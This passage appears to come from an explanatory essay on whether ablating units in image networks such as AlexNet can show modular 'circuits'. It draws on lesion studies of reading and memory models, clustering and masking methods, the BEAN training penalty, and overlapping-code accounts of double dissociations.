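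Removing connections from the letters to the hidden units mainly harmed abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete words. Two patients showed similar patterns. One read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones, and the other read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones. But every word used both sets of connections. Abstract words relied less on the clean-up units and more on the direct route from the letters because they had few features.

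Plaut also found that removals of the same size could have quite different effects, and he warned against drawing conclusions from single cases. His warning applies to the clothing experiment, which removed one circuit from one network.

Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated the test with a simpler network without hidden units. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and removed a random 10% to 80% of one set of connections. Damaging the connections from letters to meaning made most copies worse at abstract words but some worse at concrete ones. Damaging the connections among the meaning units harmed concrete words more in almost every case.

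Their criterion for a double dissociation is weak, because it requires only that some copies lean one way and some the other, which random scatter can produce. Each word has at most four letters, so a unit for a feature of meaning gets its direct input through only a few connections, and losing one can matter a great deal. The almost uniform result for the meaning connections is more informative, because it shows that even this simple network developed some division of labour.

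A different objection is that a unit can matter mainly for one task without doing anything specific to that task. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording simulated an early computer chip, which does have modules, and removed its transistors one at a time while it ran three video games. Some removals stopped only one of the games. Each of those transistors performs a simple operation that the game depends on, so it would be wrong to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". A unit in the clothing circuit could likewise detect something general, such as folds or hanging shapes, that matters a lot for clothing stores and little elsewhere. The ablation result would be real, but "clothing" would be the wrong description of what the unit detects.

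### What lesions can still show

Davies replies that these counterexamples refute only a claim that researchers never needed to make, because no evidence in any science logically guarantees an explanatory theory. A double dissociation is useful if it makes one theory more credible than its rivals. His example comes from memory research in the 1960s, when the leading theory held that information could enter long-term memory only through short-term memory. A patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material at a normal rate. His case was strong evidence against the leading theory, although it did not prove that memory consists of two modules.

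The ablation results count against the simplest alternative to the circuit claim, which is that some classes are fragile and any removal harms them in the same order. Aqueducts were the worst-hit class in one experiment but were not among the classes listed in the other. The results are much weaker evidence against an arrangement in which the circuits overlap.

Bullinaria thinks the disagreement with Plaut is mostly about the word "module". The two sets of connections in Plaut's network contribute differently to concrete and abstract words, so one could reasonably call them partly specialised. Local specialisation is a matter of degree, and a lesion can measure it even where no sharp boundary exists.

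He also argues that many computer-simulated dissociations appear only because the networks are too small. To check for this, he compares what one unit contributes to an output with the total input to that output:

contribution ratio = contribution of one unit / sum of all contributions.

If the contributions are 5, −4 and 1, the total is 2 and the first unit has a ratio of 2.5. Removing it changes the total from 2 to −3, which could reverse the answer. In a network with hundreds of small contributions, removing one unit hardly changes the total. In Bullinaria's tests, a network with 30 hidden units had many ratios well above 1, while one with 100 had very few. He found that avoiding such artefacts can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

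Bullinaria's larger networks still showed one-way dissociations. They learned regular and frequent patterns first and lost them last when he removed connections. A similar effect could make some scene classes more robust than others without any specialised groups. Opposite deficits were much harder to obtain, but he produced them by making the irregular patterns much more frequent than the regular ones. Researchers therefore need to check whether two classes differ in several ways that affect their robustness before treating opposite deficits as evidence of modules.

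AlexNet is far larger than these networks, but its units' contributions are not necessarily small. Removing just the bed unit lowered performance on bedrooms by 15 points. Calculating the ratios for the 27 clothing units would show whether a few of them account for most of the damage. If so, the result would reflect those units rather than the circuit as a group.

Chater, who worked with Bullinaria on these simulations, concludes that double dissociation is not, in general, a reliable way to reveal cognitive structure. Researchers have to judge each case individually, together with other evidence.

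### More direct tests

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) tested for clustered wiring in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* by applying spectral clustering to network weights. They found that trained networks often divide into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between them, and they introduced two training methods that make networks easier to divide. The clustering does not show what the groups do. Hod and colleagues later extended the method, and when they removed such clusters from image networks, the typical cluster was not especially important to particular classes. Clustered wiring is therefore poor evidence for modules that each serve a few related scenes.

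Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for specialised weights. They kept a trained network's weights fixed and learned a mask, an on-off switch for each weight, that preserved performance on a chosen task. When they learned a mask for image classification with one class left out, accuracy fell much more on that class than on the others. This suggests that each class depends partly on weights that are not needed for the other classes. The test is evidence about the hidden layers only if the mask cannot simply delete the weights leading into the missing class's output unit.

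The mask experiment supports local specialization, but only for single classes. The circuit claim requires several related classes to share a group. If every class had its own group, removing the clothing store group would not impair recognition of closets or dressing rooms. The claim about related tasks could therefore be false even in a highly specialized network.

Independence is harder to show in a convolutional network. The 1,000 category circuits that Andrade and colleagues extracted from AlexNet in 2026 work well with most of the network removed. But earlier versions of these circuits kept nearly all of the first layer, so they are better described as overlapping routes than separate parts.

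### Training a network to form groups

Another approach is to build modules on purpose and see whether ablation detects them. Gao, Ascoli and Zhao (2019), in *BEAN*, added a penalty to training that discourages units with similar outgoing connections from being active on different images. The idea comes from neuroscience, where neurons that are active together tend to form connections. For two units i and j in the same layer, the penalty is

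penalty = Aᵢⱼ × (activity of i − activity of j)²,

averaged over all pairs and images. Aᵢⱼ measures how far the two units connect to the same units in the next layer. To calculate it, Gao and colleagues convert each weight to a strength between 0 and 1, multiply the strengths of the two units' connections to each next-layer unit, and average the products. Suppose the next layer has two units, and i and j connect to the first with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 but have no connection to the second. Then Aᵢⱼ = (0.9 × 0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.36.

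Training can reduce the penalty by making the two units respond alike or by giving them different connections. Either change makes the groups clearer. A stricter version, BEAN-2, is meant to require at least two shared connections, but its formula is the square of Aᵢⱼ, so a single shared connection still counts. In the example, the value becomes 0.13. Squaring shrinks small values more than large ones, so the penalty falls mainly on pairs with very similar connections.

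Gao and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, to recognise handwritten digits. With BEAN-2, the units in its last hidden layer formed ten groups, each active mainly for one digit. The researchers then removed the units that responded most to each digit, one digit at a time. In the ordinary network, there was no clear link between the digit those units responded to most and the digits the network then recognised less well. With the penalty, and especially with BEAN-2, removing a group mainly impaired recognition of its own digit.

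This result is a positive control because it shows that ablation can reveal specialised groups when training has created them. It also shows that the same procedure does not find such groups in every network. But the layer feeds directly into ten output units, one for each digit, so a penalty that ties activity to outgoing connections will almost inevitably produce one group per digit there. Gao and colleagues note that the penalty's effect on earlier layers is unclear. The groups also serve single classes instead of several related ones. Training a scene network with the same penalty in its earlier layers could test whether groups for shared objects appear.

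### Overlapping codes as an alternative

The main alternative to separate modules is an overlapping code, in which each unit supports several classes and similar classes share many units. These two ideas have also competed to explain how the brain stores meanings. In *Category-Specific Naming and Comprehension Impairment*, Hillis and Caramazza (1991) described one patient whose knowledge of animal words was unusually well preserved and another in whom it was unusually impaired. They took this as evidence that the brain organises word meanings by category. The *Commentary on Thomas* mentions similar arguments based on living things and artefacts.

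Malharin and colleagues describe an account that does not rely on categories. Living things share more features than artefacts do, and shared features support each other, so random damage to a single system can affect the two differently. In their own network, damage to the meaning connections had the opposite effect, impairing concrete words more because their features overlapped more. Shared features could therefore either protect related scenes from damage or make them easier to confuse.

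An overlapping code can produce a perfect double dissociation. Imagine 12 classes arranged in a circle so that neighbours look alike, and 12 units numbered in the same way. Each class depends equally on the unit with its own number and on the two units beside it. The table shows how many of its three units a class loses in two experiments:

| Units removed | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Class 9 |
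|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Removing units 2 to 4 eliminates performance on class 3 but leaves class 9 intact, while removing units 8 to 10 does the reverse. Performance on related classes also falls together. Yet there are no modules, because every unit overlaps with its neighbours in the same way. Removing units 3 to 5 would have given an equally clean result centred on class 4. Davies quotes a similar illustration from Shallice, in which two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field would form a double dissociation because each could see where the other could not, even though the field is continuous.

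This picture fits most of what Massidda and Bacciu found. It explains why removing units for one kind of object should mainly harm places that contain or resemble that object. It also fits their remark about polysemantic units, and the fact that a circuit's boundary shifts with the similarity threshold. Telling an overlapping code from separate modules would take experiments that look for a boundary in the network itself:

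| Experiment | If clothing units form a module | If the code overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Rank all 365 classes by their accuracy drop | Several classes drop, and the rest stay near zero | The drops decline gradually |
| Remove different halves of the circuit | Both halves harm the same classes | Each half harms a partly different set |
| Replace circuit units one by one with the most similar units outside it | The damage to clothing classes shrinks quickly | The damage moves gradually to neighbouring classes |
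| Remove outside units that are equally active on clothes | Clothing classes suffer less than without the circuit | Clothing classes suffer about as much |

The published figures from the first two experiments give weak evidence about modularity. When the aqueduct circuit was removed, the listed drops varied fairly gradually across classes, from 0.23 to 0.05. A module could produce the same pattern if some classes relied on it more than others. Removing only the "jersey" units mainly harmed recognition of shops, while removing the whole clothing circuit also harmed recognition of dressing rooms and closets. This fits an overlapping code slightly better than a module, but the difference for dressing rooms may be as small as three photographs.
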